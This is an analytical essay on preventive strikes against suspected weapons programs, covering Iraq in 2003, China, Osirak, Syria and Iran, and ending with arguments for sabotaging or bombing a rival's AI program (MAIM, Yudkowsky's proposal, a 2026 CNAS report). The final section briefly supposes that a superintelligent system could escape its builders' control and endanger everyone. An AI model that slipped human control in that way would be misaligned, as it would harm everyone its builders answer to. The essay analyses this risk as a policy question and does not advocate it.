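By then, inspectors had been back in Iraq for ten weeks. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, had told the Council on January 27 that Iraq was giving access to every site, according to UN News' *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance'* (2003). He also said Iraq didn't seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament.

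Blix (2003) reported more progress on March 7 in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*. Iraq had begun destroying missiles that exceeded the permitted range, 34 of them so far. "We are not watching the breaking of toothpicks," he said. His teams had looked for mobile laboratories and underground weapons sites and found none. But Iraq had produced few new documents, and of the 38 people inspectors had asked for private interviews, only 10 had accepted on the UN's terms. He said settling the remaining questions would take "not years, nor weeks, but months".

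The nuclear inspectors had a clearer result. In *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, a report to the Council on the same day, IAEA director Mohamed ElBaradei said that they had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites and found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons program. He added that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges and that the Niger documents were not authentic.

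Democracy Now! (2003) reported that Powell repeated the claim about the tubes after ElBaradei had rejected it. On March 16 Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong, and that the IAEA had consistently underestimated Iraq or missed what it was doing. The agency's failures before 1991 gave his complaint some basis, but by 2003 its inspectors had far more access.

The agencies had only moderate confidence in their nuclear judgment. If that meant a 70 percent chance of a revived program, one clean result from inspections as reliable as those in the last section's example would have lowered the chance to 21 percent, and a second to 3 percent. A sincere accuser could still have worried at 21 percent, but would have had a strong reason to wait for the second result.

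Inspectors left Iraq on March 18. Blix recalled in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* (2003) that he presented his plan for the remaining work the next day, the day the war began.

### Deaths and costs

The Costs of War project at Brown University estimated in 2023 that violence in the war had killed about 280,000 to 315,000 people in Iraq, most of them civilians. About 4,500 American service members died. In a household survey published in PLOS Medicine in 2013, Hagopian and colleagues also counted indirect deaths, such as those from failing medical care. They estimated about 405,000 excess deaths up to mid-2011, with an uncertainty range of 48,000 to 751,000.

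The Brown project put American spending on the wars in Iraq and Syria at about $1.8 trillion by 2023, or $2.9 trillion including veterans' care until 2050. Before the war, Nordhaus estimated that it would cost $1.9 trillion over a decade in a bad case. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because his includes wider economic losses and the project's include the fighting in Syria.

Suppose the invasion had been certain to prevent a possible attack that would have killed 500,000 people. A war that killed 300,000 would have saved lives on average only if the chance of that attack was above 60 percent. Officials didn't expect so many deaths, partly because they planned for a short war.

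### What the inquiries found

The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had probably destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. It found no substantial chemical stockpiles. It traced the tubes to the rocket program, where engineers had tightened the specifications partly to please their superiors. So Iraq was not an active threat of the kind Bush described, but the group also found signs that Saddam hoped to revive the nuclear program once sanctions ended.

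The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any analyst's judgment. The analysts unanimously denied that it had, but they would have had reasons not to admit it. The commission also described analysts who could see that war was coming, and managers who rewarded agreement. Two analysts who pressed for corrections after the invasion had to leave their office. The commission had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence they received.

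In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the underlying intelligence did not support most of the main judgments in the 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons programs. In 2008 it compared officials' speeches with what the agencies had told them. Most statements about Iraq's weapons matched the intelligence, though they left out disagreements among the agencies. Statements implying a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda did not match it, and the available intelligence contradicted the claim that Saddam was prepared to give weapons of mass destruction to terrorists. Most Republicans on the committee voted against the 2008 report, but its findings on terrorism are still important because the alleged link to terrorists was the reason officials gave for thinking that deterrence would fail.

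Britain's Chilcot inquiry reported in 2016 that the government had joined the invasion before exhausting peaceful options. It found that Prime Minister Tony Blair had presented the threat with unjustified certainty, but found no evidence that his office had improperly influenced the text of the government's 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons.

### The four tests

The evidence that the administration chose war early is strong. *The Bush Doctrine and War with Iraq* (Record, 2003) cites reports that, one day after September 11, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and his deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, suggested attacking Iraq. Richard Haass, the State Department's head of policy planning, recalled that in July 2002 he raised doubts about the war to Rice, who told him, in effect, not to bother because the decision had been made.

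The best-known evidence is the Downing Street memo, the minutes of a meeting Blair held on July 23, 2002. Richard Dearlove, the head of British foreign intelligence, had just returned from Washington. According to the minutes, he said Bush wanted to remove Saddam by force and "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". Foreign Secretary Jack Straw thought the case was "thin".

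The memo is good evidence that, more than two months before the intelligence estimate, senior British officials believed the Americans had settled on war. It is weaker evidence about how the Americans handled intelligence, since it is a British summary of Dearlove's impressions. It doesn't show that anyone made up the claim that Iraq had the weapons. At the same meeting, the head of the British armed forces raised the possibility that Saddam would use weapons of mass destruction on the first day of the war.

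Losing much of the evidence for an Iraqi nuclear bomb made no visible difference to the administration's plan to invade, although the bomb had been its most frightening argument. The IAEA had rejected the two best-known nuclear claims by March 7, and the invasion began twelve days later. The administration could still point to unanswered questions about chemical and biological weapons.

Unequal treatment is harder to judge. Record observed that North Korea had a far more advanced nuclear program, yet nobody in the administration was talking about war there. Straw similarly said that Iraq's capability was less than that of Libya, North Korea or Iran. The administration could reply that a war with North Korea would have been much more destructive, because its artillery could shell Seoul. That would justify not attacking North Korea, but it would not justify exaggerating the danger from Iraq.

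A better comparison is with a cheap measure against the same threat, a program that helped Russia destroy its own stocks of weapons of mass destruction. Record noted that the administration had tried to cut the program's funding. If the main fear was that terrorists would get such weapons, these poorly guarded stocks were an obvious place to start.

The administration did try a response less drastic than war when it went to the UN and got inspectors back into Iraq. Its defenders argue that sanctions, limited bombing and earlier inspections had failed for 11 years, and that Iraq was cooperating only because an army was waiting on its border. Blix thought that outside pressure had probably helped, and the troops couldn't stay there forever. Still, the administration didn't give the new inspections time to work. Blix was asking for months, and the intelligence agencies thought that an Iraqi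 bomb was probably years away.

The administration therefore did poorly on at least three of the tests in the case of Iraq. The results suggest that evidence about weapons didn't determine whether it attacked, but they can't show what did.

### Three explanations

In a 2006 article and in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the analysts' conclusions were wrong but plausible, given Iraq's history and behavior. He argued that better methods would have made them less certain, but probably wouldn't have led them to conclude that Iraq was disarmed. Intelligence services in countries opposed to the war made similar mistakes, and Curveball's reports began before Bush took office, which supports his argument. Even Record, a critic of the war, wrote that there was "no question" that Saddam had chemical and biological weapons.

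Honest error by analysts explains the mistaken intelligence estimate well, but it explains the war much less well. The administration was planning to attack before the agencies wrote the estimate, and honest error can't explain why officials made claims about the aluminum tubes and al-Qaeda that many of those analysts didn't believe.

Another explanation is that officials were sincerely afraid after September 2001. The historian Melvyn Leffler, who interviewed many of them for *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023), argues that Bush wanted above all to prevent another attack and hoped for a long time that threats would make Saddam give way. Debs and Monteiro, applying their model of preventive war, also treat the invasion as a case in which uncertainty led to an attack on a state without weapons of mass destruction.

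Fear explains why American leaders found a risk unacceptable in 2002 that they had tolerated in 2000. It explains less well their impatience in March 2003, when inspectors were reducing the uncertainty, or the attempt to spend less on securing Russian weapons. It also does not easily explain why American forces failed to stop looters from entering Tuwaitha, where Iraq kept its uranium, in April 2003, though poor planning may be enough to explain that failure.

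The third explanation is that the administration wanted the war for other reasons. In a 2019 article in *Security Studies*, the political scientist Ahsan Butt argues that the United States attacked Iraq to demonstrate its power after the humiliation of the September 11 attacks, and that Afghanistan was too weak an enemy to serve this purpose. Other writers emphasize oil, Israel's security or the hope of spreading democracy. Wolfowitz told *Vanity Fair* in 2003 that officials had settled on weapons of mass destruction as the main justification for bureaucratic reasons, because it was "the one issue that everyone could agree on". He also said the weapons were a real concern, along with terrorism and Saddam's treatment of Iraqis.

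Butt's theory fits the early interest in Iraq and the indifference to the inspectors' results. But little evidence could distinguish a desire to demonstrate power from fear, since a frightened government may also want to look strong. The political scientist Frank Harvey argued in *Explaining the Iraq War* (2011) that the intelligence, the domestic pressures and Saddam's own conduct would probably have led a President Al Gore into the same war. Any theory that officials knew Iraq was unarmed also has to explain why they sent soldiers in with chemical protection suits, and why they would choose a justification that was bound to be disproved within months.

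Kaufmann's work on threat inflation concerns how the Bush administration sold the war, so it is compatible with officials having acted out of either fear or ulterior motives. It explains their one-sided use of evidence better than Jervis does. It is weaker at explaining why many foreign governments and members of the Clinton administration already believed Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before Bush's officials began making the case for war.

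The most likely account combines these explanations. Officials sincerely believed that Iraq had chemical or biological weapons, decided on war before checking carefully, and then greatly exaggerated what they knew about the nuclear program and al-Qaeda to support that decision. The weapons as a whole were a pretext only if the administration would have invaded even if it had believed Iraq was unarmed, and the evidence doesn't settle this. In an interview reproduced in Iran Watch's *National Security Advisor, Dr. Condoleezza Rice, Discusses the War in Iraq*, Tim Russert asked Rice whether the missing stockpiles had given her second thoughts about the need for war. She replied, "Absolutely not," because Saddam had been a threat for 12 years.

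## Other decisions to attack or spare suspected weapons programs

The invasion of Iraq is only one case, so it can't show whether governments usually rely on evidence when they choose which suspected weapons programs to attack. Since 1941, governments have often considered destroying another state's nuclear program and have usually decided not to. Those decisions are as useful to study as the attacks, because a government that relies on evidence should sometimes decide not to attack.

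### China, 1960 to 1964

Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000) uses declassified documents to trace how two American presidents dealt with China's nuclear program. According to one adviser, President Kennedy expected a Chinese test to be the "most significant and worst event of the 1960s". In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable". Another official remembered Kennedy musing about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese facilities.

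By then nobody in Washington doubted that the program existed, but American analysts got many of the details wrong. They assumed the first Chinese bomb would use plutonium, and they mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. China was instead enriching uranium at Lanzhou. In mid-1963 American officials thought the Lanzhou plant had fewer than half the stages it needed to make bomb material, but it was only months away from making it.

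These mistakes would have mattered in an attack. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, came to Washington to propose commando raids on China's nuclear sites. Kennedy asked him whether 300 to 500 men could reach Baotou without being shot down. Commandos who reached Baotou would have found no reactor there, and the plant at Lanzhou would have kept running. Taiwan's government also had its own reason to want a raid, because it still hoped to reconquer the mainland.

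Officials had talked about using force, but no civilian had studied in detail what an attack would achieve until Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department, was given the job. He had already concluded that China wanted the bomb mainly to deter an attack, and would stay cautious because the United States could strike China while China couldn't strike back at American territory. In April 1964 he compared four ways of destroying the facilities, from an American air raid to an airdrop of Taiwanese saboteurs. Success might remove India's immediate reason for building a bomb, and perhaps Japan's. But the attackers might miss sites they didn't know about, and China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. At best an attack would delay China's program by four or five years, by which time China would probably have rebuilt the facilities underground.

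Johnson did not doubt that the program was real, but he concluded that the threat did not justify great political damage or high military risks. In terms of the earlier formula, p × H > C, the probability (p) was close to 100 percent, but he thought the harm (H) was smaller than Kennedy feared and the cost of acting (C) was larger. When C is greater than H, the threshold is above 100 percent, so even certainty doesn't justify an attack.

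George Rathjens of the government's arms control agency later objected that Johnson had underestimated the harm. He argued that losing two or three of its largest cities would devastate the United States far more than it would China, and that Johnson had given too little weight to discouraging other countries from building bombs.

On September 15, 1964, President Lyndon Johnson approved his advisers' recommendation to let China test a bomb rather than take "unprovoked unilateral" military action. They left open an attack if war broke out or if the Soviet Union would join in, but the Soviet ambassador wasn't interested. Johnson was also running as the peace candidate in an election seven weeks away, and he was anxious to keep China out of the war in Vietnam. China exploded its first bomb on October 16, although an August estimate had predicted that it wouldn't do so before the end of the year.

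Burr and Richelson think an attack would undoubtedly have done far more harm than good. They are probably right, since China did not become more aggressive towards its neighbors as Kennedy had feared. But Rathjens's worry about other countries had some basis, since India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and Pakistan followed with its own program. It is hard to know whether delaying China's program by four or five years would have prevented either.

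### Osirak, 1981

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. The reactor was under IAEA safeguards, so inspectors checked whether Iraq was diverting the reactor's fuel. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, did not think this was enough. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, quotes him as saying afterwards that Saddam Hussein "would have produced his three, four, five bombs", and that another Holocaust would have followed.

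Begin spoke as though Iraq were certain to get plutonium from the reactor, build bombs and use them on Israel. His own advisers were less sure, and the heads of military intelligence and of Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, both opposed the raid. But if the threshold for attack falls as the stakes rise, it would be very low when the possible harm was the destruction of the country. The raid also did little harm by comparison, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian.

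The Israeli government also argued that it would soon lose its last chance to attack. It expected the reactor to start up within months, and bombing a running reactor could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. This was a reason to attack before the reactor started, but it did not show that Iraq was close to building a bomb.

Begin's opponents accused him of acting to win the election three weeks later. But he had been pressing for action for years, and his cabinet had approved a strike in October 1980, so the election may explain the timing better than the decision to attack. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid. The IAEA's director general said it was also an attack on the agency's safeguards.

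Later evidence supported Begin's suspicion of Saddam but not his account of the reactor. The Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer summarized this evidence in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* in October 2011. She wrote that Iraq had meant to use Osirak to learn skills it would need if it later got a more suitable reactor outside the inspectors' reach, not to produce plutonium for weapons. After the raid, Iraq began a far more focused and determined effort to build a bomb, and by the 1991 Gulf War it was close to being able to make one.

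The American political scientist Dan Reiter has also disputed the raid's reputation as a success, arguing that it may have made Saddam more committed to getting nuclear weapons. An Iraqi defector, Khidhir Hamza, said in 2003 that the program had grown from 400 staff to 7,000 after the bombing. He is a poor witness, because he told senators in 2002 that Iraq could have enough uranium for three bombs by 2005. But inspectors found the large secret program after the Gulf War, so the general point doesn't depend on his testimony.

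Defenders of the raid can answer that Saddam would probably have wanted a bomb anyway, and that without Osirak he had to start again with harder methods. As defense secretary in 1991, Cheney thanked the Israeli air force's former commander for making the Gulf War easier. It is still disputed whether Iraq would have been closer to a bomb by 1991 if Israel had left the reactor alone, since that depends on what Saddam would have done if he had had more time and felt less threatened.

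### Syria, 2007

In the spring of 2007, Israel showed the United States photographs of a building at al-Kibar, in the Syrian desert. American intelligence agencies were highly confident that it was a nuclear reactor and that North Korea had helped build it. They had only low confidence that it was part of a weapons program, because they hadn't found a plant for extracting plutonium from the used fuel or any work on a bomb.

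When analysts report low confidence in a conclusion, they mean that their evidence is thin, and they may still think the conclusion is likely. Intelligence officials told reporters in April 2008 that the reactor was ill suited to research and had no equipment for supplying electricity, which left few innocent explanations for it.

Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked Bush to bomb the building. In his memoir, *Decision Points*, Bush recalls replying that he couldn't justify an attack "unless my intelligence agencies stand up and say it's a weapons program". As Fuhrmann notes, Bush also wrote that the Air Force could destroy the target with "no sweat", but that bombing a sovereign country without warning would cause "severe blowback". He preferred to expose the reactor publicly and demand that Syria dismantle it.

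Four years after invading Iraq, Bush was requiring much stronger evidence for an attack than he had proposed in 2002. A critic could say this was because he had never wanted to overthrow the Syrian government as much as Saddam's. But the Iraq war had also damaged his intelligence agencies' reputation so badly that few governments would have accepted another American accusation without strong proof.

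Israel bombed the reactor on September 6, 2007, before it began operating. Syria denied that the building was a reactor and bulldozed the site, but in 2011 the IAEA concluded that it very likely had been one. Syria did not retaliate, and few governments condemned the attack. No evidence has emerged that Syria tried to build another reactor. In 2014 the Islamic State, a jihadist group, overran the surrounding region.

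Of the attacks discussed here, this one is the most likely to have worked. It also shows the risk of requiring a high standard of proof. If Israel had followed Bush's rule and diplomacy had failed, Syria could have started a reactor that was probably meant for making bombs.

### Iran, June 2025

American intelligence assessments of Iran's nuclear weapons program were consistent between 2007 and 2025. In 2007 the agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had stopped the program in 2003, though it was still enriching uranium. In March 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told the Senate that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorized the program. She added that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a country without nuclear weapons.

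The IAEA later estimated that by mid-June Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Enriching it to the roughly 90 percent used in bombs would have taken little further work and yielded enough for about ten weapons. On June 12 the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations.

Israel attacked the next day. Its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran had taken new steps to turn the uranium into weapons and could produce one within a year, perhaps a few months. CNN reported that American intelligence thought Iran was up to three years from being able to build a bomb and deliver it to a target. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon.

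These estimates measure different things. Enriching the uranium would have taken weeks, building a crude device perhaps months, and fitting a warhead to a missile much longer. An accuser can cite the shortest of the three without saying anything false. None of them measures how likely Iran's leaders were to decide to build a bomb, and American intelligence thought they had not made that decision.

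President Trump said of Gabbard's testimony, "I don't care what she said," and insisted that Iran had been very close to a weapon. Gabbard then said that Iran could assemble one within weeks to months if it decided to. On June 22 American bombers and missiles struck the enrichment sites at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. Secretary of State Marco Rubio was asked that day whether the United States had evidence that Khamenei had ordered a weapon. He called the question "irrelevant" and said Iran had everything it needed to make one.

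Rubio's reply, like Suskind's version of the one-percent doctrine, made further analysis unnecessary. But Rubio had much better evidence than Cheney had in 2001, because inspectors had weighed Iran's uranium. He was in effect proposing to act on Iran's capability, whatever its leaders intended.

The fighting killed about a thousand people in Iran and about thirty in Israel before it ended on June 24. Trump said the sites had been "obliterated". In a leaked early assessment, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the strikes had set back Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer say where the enriched uranium was.

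That loss made later accusations harder to judge. Before the attack, outsiders could check claims about the size of the stock against inspectors' measurements. Afterwards they had to rely much more on what the accusers' intelligence services chose to tell them, and Iran could no longer clear itself even if it wanted to.

### Iran, 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. Trump said the aim was to eliminate "imminent threats" from its government, and he urged Iranians to take over the government when the bombing stopped. A week earlier, his envoy Steve Witkoff had said Iran was probably a week away from having material for a bomb.

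This was hard to reconcile with the administration's account of the previous summer. Gabbard told the Senate in written testimony in March that the 2025 strikes had destroyed Iran's enrichment program and that Iran had made no effort since then to rebuild its capacity. If so, Iran was further from a bomb in February 2026 than in June 2025. The administration could reply that the missing uranium was still dangerous and that Iran's missiles were a threat by themselves. Both concerns were reasonable, but neither showed that an attack was about to happen.

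The two countries negotiated until two days before the war. On February 27 Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, said on American television that Iran had agreed not to stockpile enriched uranium. He had an interest in making the talks sound successful, and Iran might not have kept its word. Still, an accuser that mainly feared a bomb had a strong reason to test Iran's commitment, particularly since Iran's enrichment plants were in ruins and the accuser had time.

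The attack killed Khamenei on the first day. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at Gulf states that hosted American forces, and largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil. More than a decade earlier, Fuhrmann had listed the strait's closure among the likely consequences of attacking Iran.

The nuclear results are less clear. Bombing can't destroy Iranian engineers' knowledge or remove uranium that nobody can find. Iran's new leaders have a stronger motive than their predecessors to get a deterrent, but they have fewer means and more reason to expect Israel to discover an attempt.

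The case for a pretext is therefore stronger in 2026 than in 2025. The stated danger had shrunk, the justification changed several times, and the president openly had another goal. He may still have feared an Iranian bomb, since a government may want to overthrow an enemy partly because it expects that enemy to build one eventually.

### Delay or acceleration

After Israel's attack on Syria in 2007, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps began collecting every case since 1941 in which a state had attacked another's nuclear facilities. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012) reports that some attacks had slowed the target's progress, but that the conditions that made this possible were mostly absent in Iran.

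A study of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 found that peacetime raids caused modest delays. Wartime raids were less effective because attackers missed their targets or didn't know where the targets were. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, American bombers left some Iraqi nuclear sites untouched because the United States hadn't discovered them.

An attack works best when a program depends on a single site and on foreign suppliers, as Iraq's and Syria's did. After the attack on Osirak, France refused to keep helping Iraq's nuclear program. Iran had spread its facilities over many sites, buried some of them, and trained enough people to rebuild.

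The Belfer Center brief similarly argues that the result of an attack depends on how advanced the program is. A state that has barely begun may find it too expensive to start again. One that is partway there might give up or decide that only a bomb will prevent the next attack. A state that can already make its own nuclear material will need less time to recover, and an attack could persuade divided leaders to build a weapon. Braut-Hegghammer placed Iran in this last group in 2011.

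The best time to attack is therefore long before a bomb is close. But that is also when the evidence for an attack and its basis in international law are weakest. If an honest government waits for good evidence, bombing may no longer do much. This is a real argument for a low threshold, but an opportunist can use it too, because early in a program it is hard to tell a serious effort from ordinary research.

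Judging an attack by how many years it delays a bomb can also overstate its benefit. Suppose an attack delays a bomb by two years but raises the chance that the state will ever build one from 20 percent to 40 percent. Whether the attacker is safer depends on how it uses those two years. The same raid could therefore look like a success after one year and a failure after ten.

### What predicts an attack

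*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) is a statistical study of which countries without nuclear weapons become targets. Its dataset covers 1941 to 2000 and includes both attacks on nuclear facilities and cases where a government seriously considered attacking them.

Three things made a country more likely to become a target:

- it had fought a violent conflict with the potential attacker
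- its government was highly autocratic
- its foreign policy interests differed from the attacker's

The estimated effect of past violence was nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, although its size is uncertain. In 2020 other researchers reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's code on their data and got the same figure. This rules out a slip in that calculation, but the estimate still rests on a small number of cases.

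Fuhrmann and Kreps found little sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation discouraged attacks, though both seem to have mattered in individual cases. India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, approved an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s and called it off at the last minute. According to Fuhrmann, India held back partly for fear of condemnation, and the likely military consequences helped deter the United States from bombing China and North Korea.

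Part of the explanation may be that the dataset includes serious plans as well as attacks, so a case still counts if a government plans an attack and then drops it because the enemy could retaliate. Hostility may explain why governments consider attacking a country, while their decisions to spare it depend more on the harm they expect to suffer.

In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the press suggested, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with it. Israel attacked in June 2025, after it and Iran had fired missiles directly at each other's territory twice in 2024 and Israel had badly damaged Iran's air defenses. The prediction was eventually wrong, but the reasoning behind it holds up fairly well.

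### Evidence or hostility

The cases can be compared by how good the evidence was, whether the two sides had fought before, and how much harm an attack was likely to cause.

| Possible attacker and target | Evidence of a weapons program | Fought before? | Expected cost of attacking | Attacked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China, 1964 | Strong | Yes | High | No |
| India and Pakistan, 1980s | Strong | Yes | High | No |
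| United States and North Korea, 1994 | Strong | Yes | High | No |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Disputed | Yes | Low | Yes |
| United States and Syria, 2007 | Reactor clear, weapons inferred | No war | Mainly political | No |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | Reactor clear, weapons inferred | Yes | Low | Yes |
| Israel and Iran, 2025 | Large uranium stock, no known order to build a bomb | Yes, in 2024 | Lower than before | Yes |

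The first three targets would have been the most likely to be attacked if the decisions had depended on evidence, but none was attacked, and all three went on to test nuclear weapons. Syria in 2007 comes closest to a controlled comparison, because Israel and the United States had much the same information about the same building. Only Israel, which borders Syria and had fought it repeatedly, bombed it.

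Algeria's case supports the same conclusion. Fuhrmann writes that Algeria may have wanted nuclear weapons and was among the last states to consider normal relations with Israel, but Israel did not attack its nuclear plants, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war.

A bomb is more dangerous in the hands of an enemy than in those of a neutral state, so a sincere accuser should have a lower threshold for attacking an enemy, even if hostility hasn't distorted its reading of the evidence. Israel, for example, had more reason to fear Syria than the United States did. But hostility also supplies ulterior motives for war, so an attack on an enemy could come from either sincere fear or those motives.

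Some evidence, however, suggests that progress towards a bomb matters as well as hostility. The Rising Powers Initiative describes a cross-national study in which a state's risk of being attacked rose as it got closer to having nuclear weapons and dropped sharply once it had them. But the study counted military conflict in general, especially over territory. A rival may use the last years before a state gets a bomb to settle an old quarrel by force, so a real weapons program could prompt an attack that is not mainly about the weapons.

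Of the two, hostility better explains who was attacked, but it doesn't explain why China, Pakistan and North Korea were spared. All three could inflict serious harm on an attacker, and the governments considering an attack knew this. Better evidence of a weapons program usually came with greater obstacles to attacking it, because the years of work that made a program easier to detect also made it harder to destroy.

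## The argument for attacking a rival's AI program

The United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, can destroy each other's cities, so an attack by one on the other's AI program would be more dangerous than any raid described in the last section. Some strategists expect such attacks anyway, and a few would support one under certain conditions.

### The argument in four premises

The case for a preventive attack on an AI program usually has four parts:

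1. If a rival builds superintelligence first, it will dominate every other country, or it will lose control of the system and endanger everyone.
2. The chance to stop the rival will soon close.
3. An attack would stop the rival's program, or delay it long enough to matter.
4. The attack would do less harm than the danger it removes.

Most of the evidence for these premises shows only what could happen, but the conclusion depends on what will happen. Treating a possibility as a certainty at any of the four steps repeats the error in the one-percent doctrine.

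The first premise also combines two dangers that call for different responses. Domination threatens only the countries that fall behind, while loss of control threatens everyone, whichever country builds the system. If two rival programs each independently have a 10 percent chance of ending in loss of control, the chance that at least one does is 19 percent. Bombing the rival's program lowers that to 10 percent, while stopping both lowers it to zero. A government that bombed its rival for fear of losing control of AI but continued its own program would therefore remove less than half of the danger. It could reply that without a rival it would have time to be careful, which is fair if it then slows down.

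### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed the best-known version of the argument. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect rivals to sabotage its AI program, perhaps with covert cyberattacks at first and, in the extreme, with strikes on data centers. If every state knows that such a bid will fail, none should make one, and nobody has to attack.

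The three authors predict that states will behave this way and recommend making the arrangement more stable. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates the prediction from the recommendation because some critics had confused them. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* made a related complaint that the paper kept presenting what its authors wanted as inevitable.

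Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the prediction into three steps. He assumes that the United States is the leader and China the saboteur, though the roles could be reversed. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he puts the chance that its sabotage will delay American development by at least six months at 60 percent. He then gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives the whole prediction about a 25 percent chance of coming true.

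These are estimates of what governments will do, not of whether an attack would be justified. The first step is about what China will believe, and that belief may be wrong.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organization, wrote one of the early critical responses to MAIM in 2025. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return, but the comparison is weak. A state with well-protected missiles can retaliate after an enemy attacks, so an uncertain warning is a reason to hold fire. Under MAIM, a state that waits until its rival has superintelligence may be unable to respond at all, so uncertainty becomes a reason to act early. MAIM therefore relies on the threat of preventive attack and has the same problems of evidence as any such attack.

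Nothing in AI development corresponds to the launch of a missile, either. Delaney points out that a leading country can add computing power in small steps, so its rival never sees a clear moment to intervene. He also gives the counterargument that vague limits can deter. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would ever shoot. That is a good argument about deterrence, but a vague limit also lets an accuser decide afterwards that its rival has crossed it.

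Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts by modeling the American and Chinese choices as a simple prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in a single round of the game each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage. This result depends on the payoffs, and sabotage may no longer be the best choice for a country that expects it to bring a serious risk of nuclear war.

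### A worldwide shutdown backed by force

Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who published Pascal's mugging, wants to stop every AI program, including those in his own country. In a March 2023 essay for *Time*, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, others should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also thought nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent such training runs. Some readers took this as a call to use nuclear weapons first, but he denied that it was.

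Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the proposal with Nate Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They want the major powers to agree to stop work toward superintelligence and to monitor the most powerful chips. If a state builds a hidden data center, they want the powers to use force only after other means have failed.

Under MAIM, rivals would attack a country for trying to get far ahead of them, while under Yudkowsky's plan, countries that had given up the technology would attack any country that built it at all. An accuser that mainly wanted to cripple a competitor would gain much less from his plan, because it would lose its own program too, though it could still sign the agreement and cheat. If China or the United States refused to sign, enforcing the agreement would mean bombing a nuclear power.

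### The CNAS report and its headlines

Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was a national security official under President Obama. In *Superpowers and AGI*, which the center published in August 2026, he assumes for the sake of analysis that AGI is imminent or already exists, and asks how it would affect US competition with China. One of his nine recommendations is that American policymakers hold an exercise on "when and how" Washington might step in to keep China from building AGI. He also recommends talks with China, better tracking of AI progress, and preparations to copy or steal AGI if China gets it first.

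News coverage made the proposal sound more like a call for war. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, summed it up as "simply bomb their data centers to smithereens". An AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents was titled *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026). *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), reported criticism that the proposal was "extremely reckless" and that Stokes had used a technology nobody had built yet as a reason to attack civilian infrastructure.

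According to Wilkins, Stokes writes that a country behind in the race could try to sabotage the leader's systems, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He is much more wary of military strikes. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, an article on a French technology site, quotes him as calling them the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

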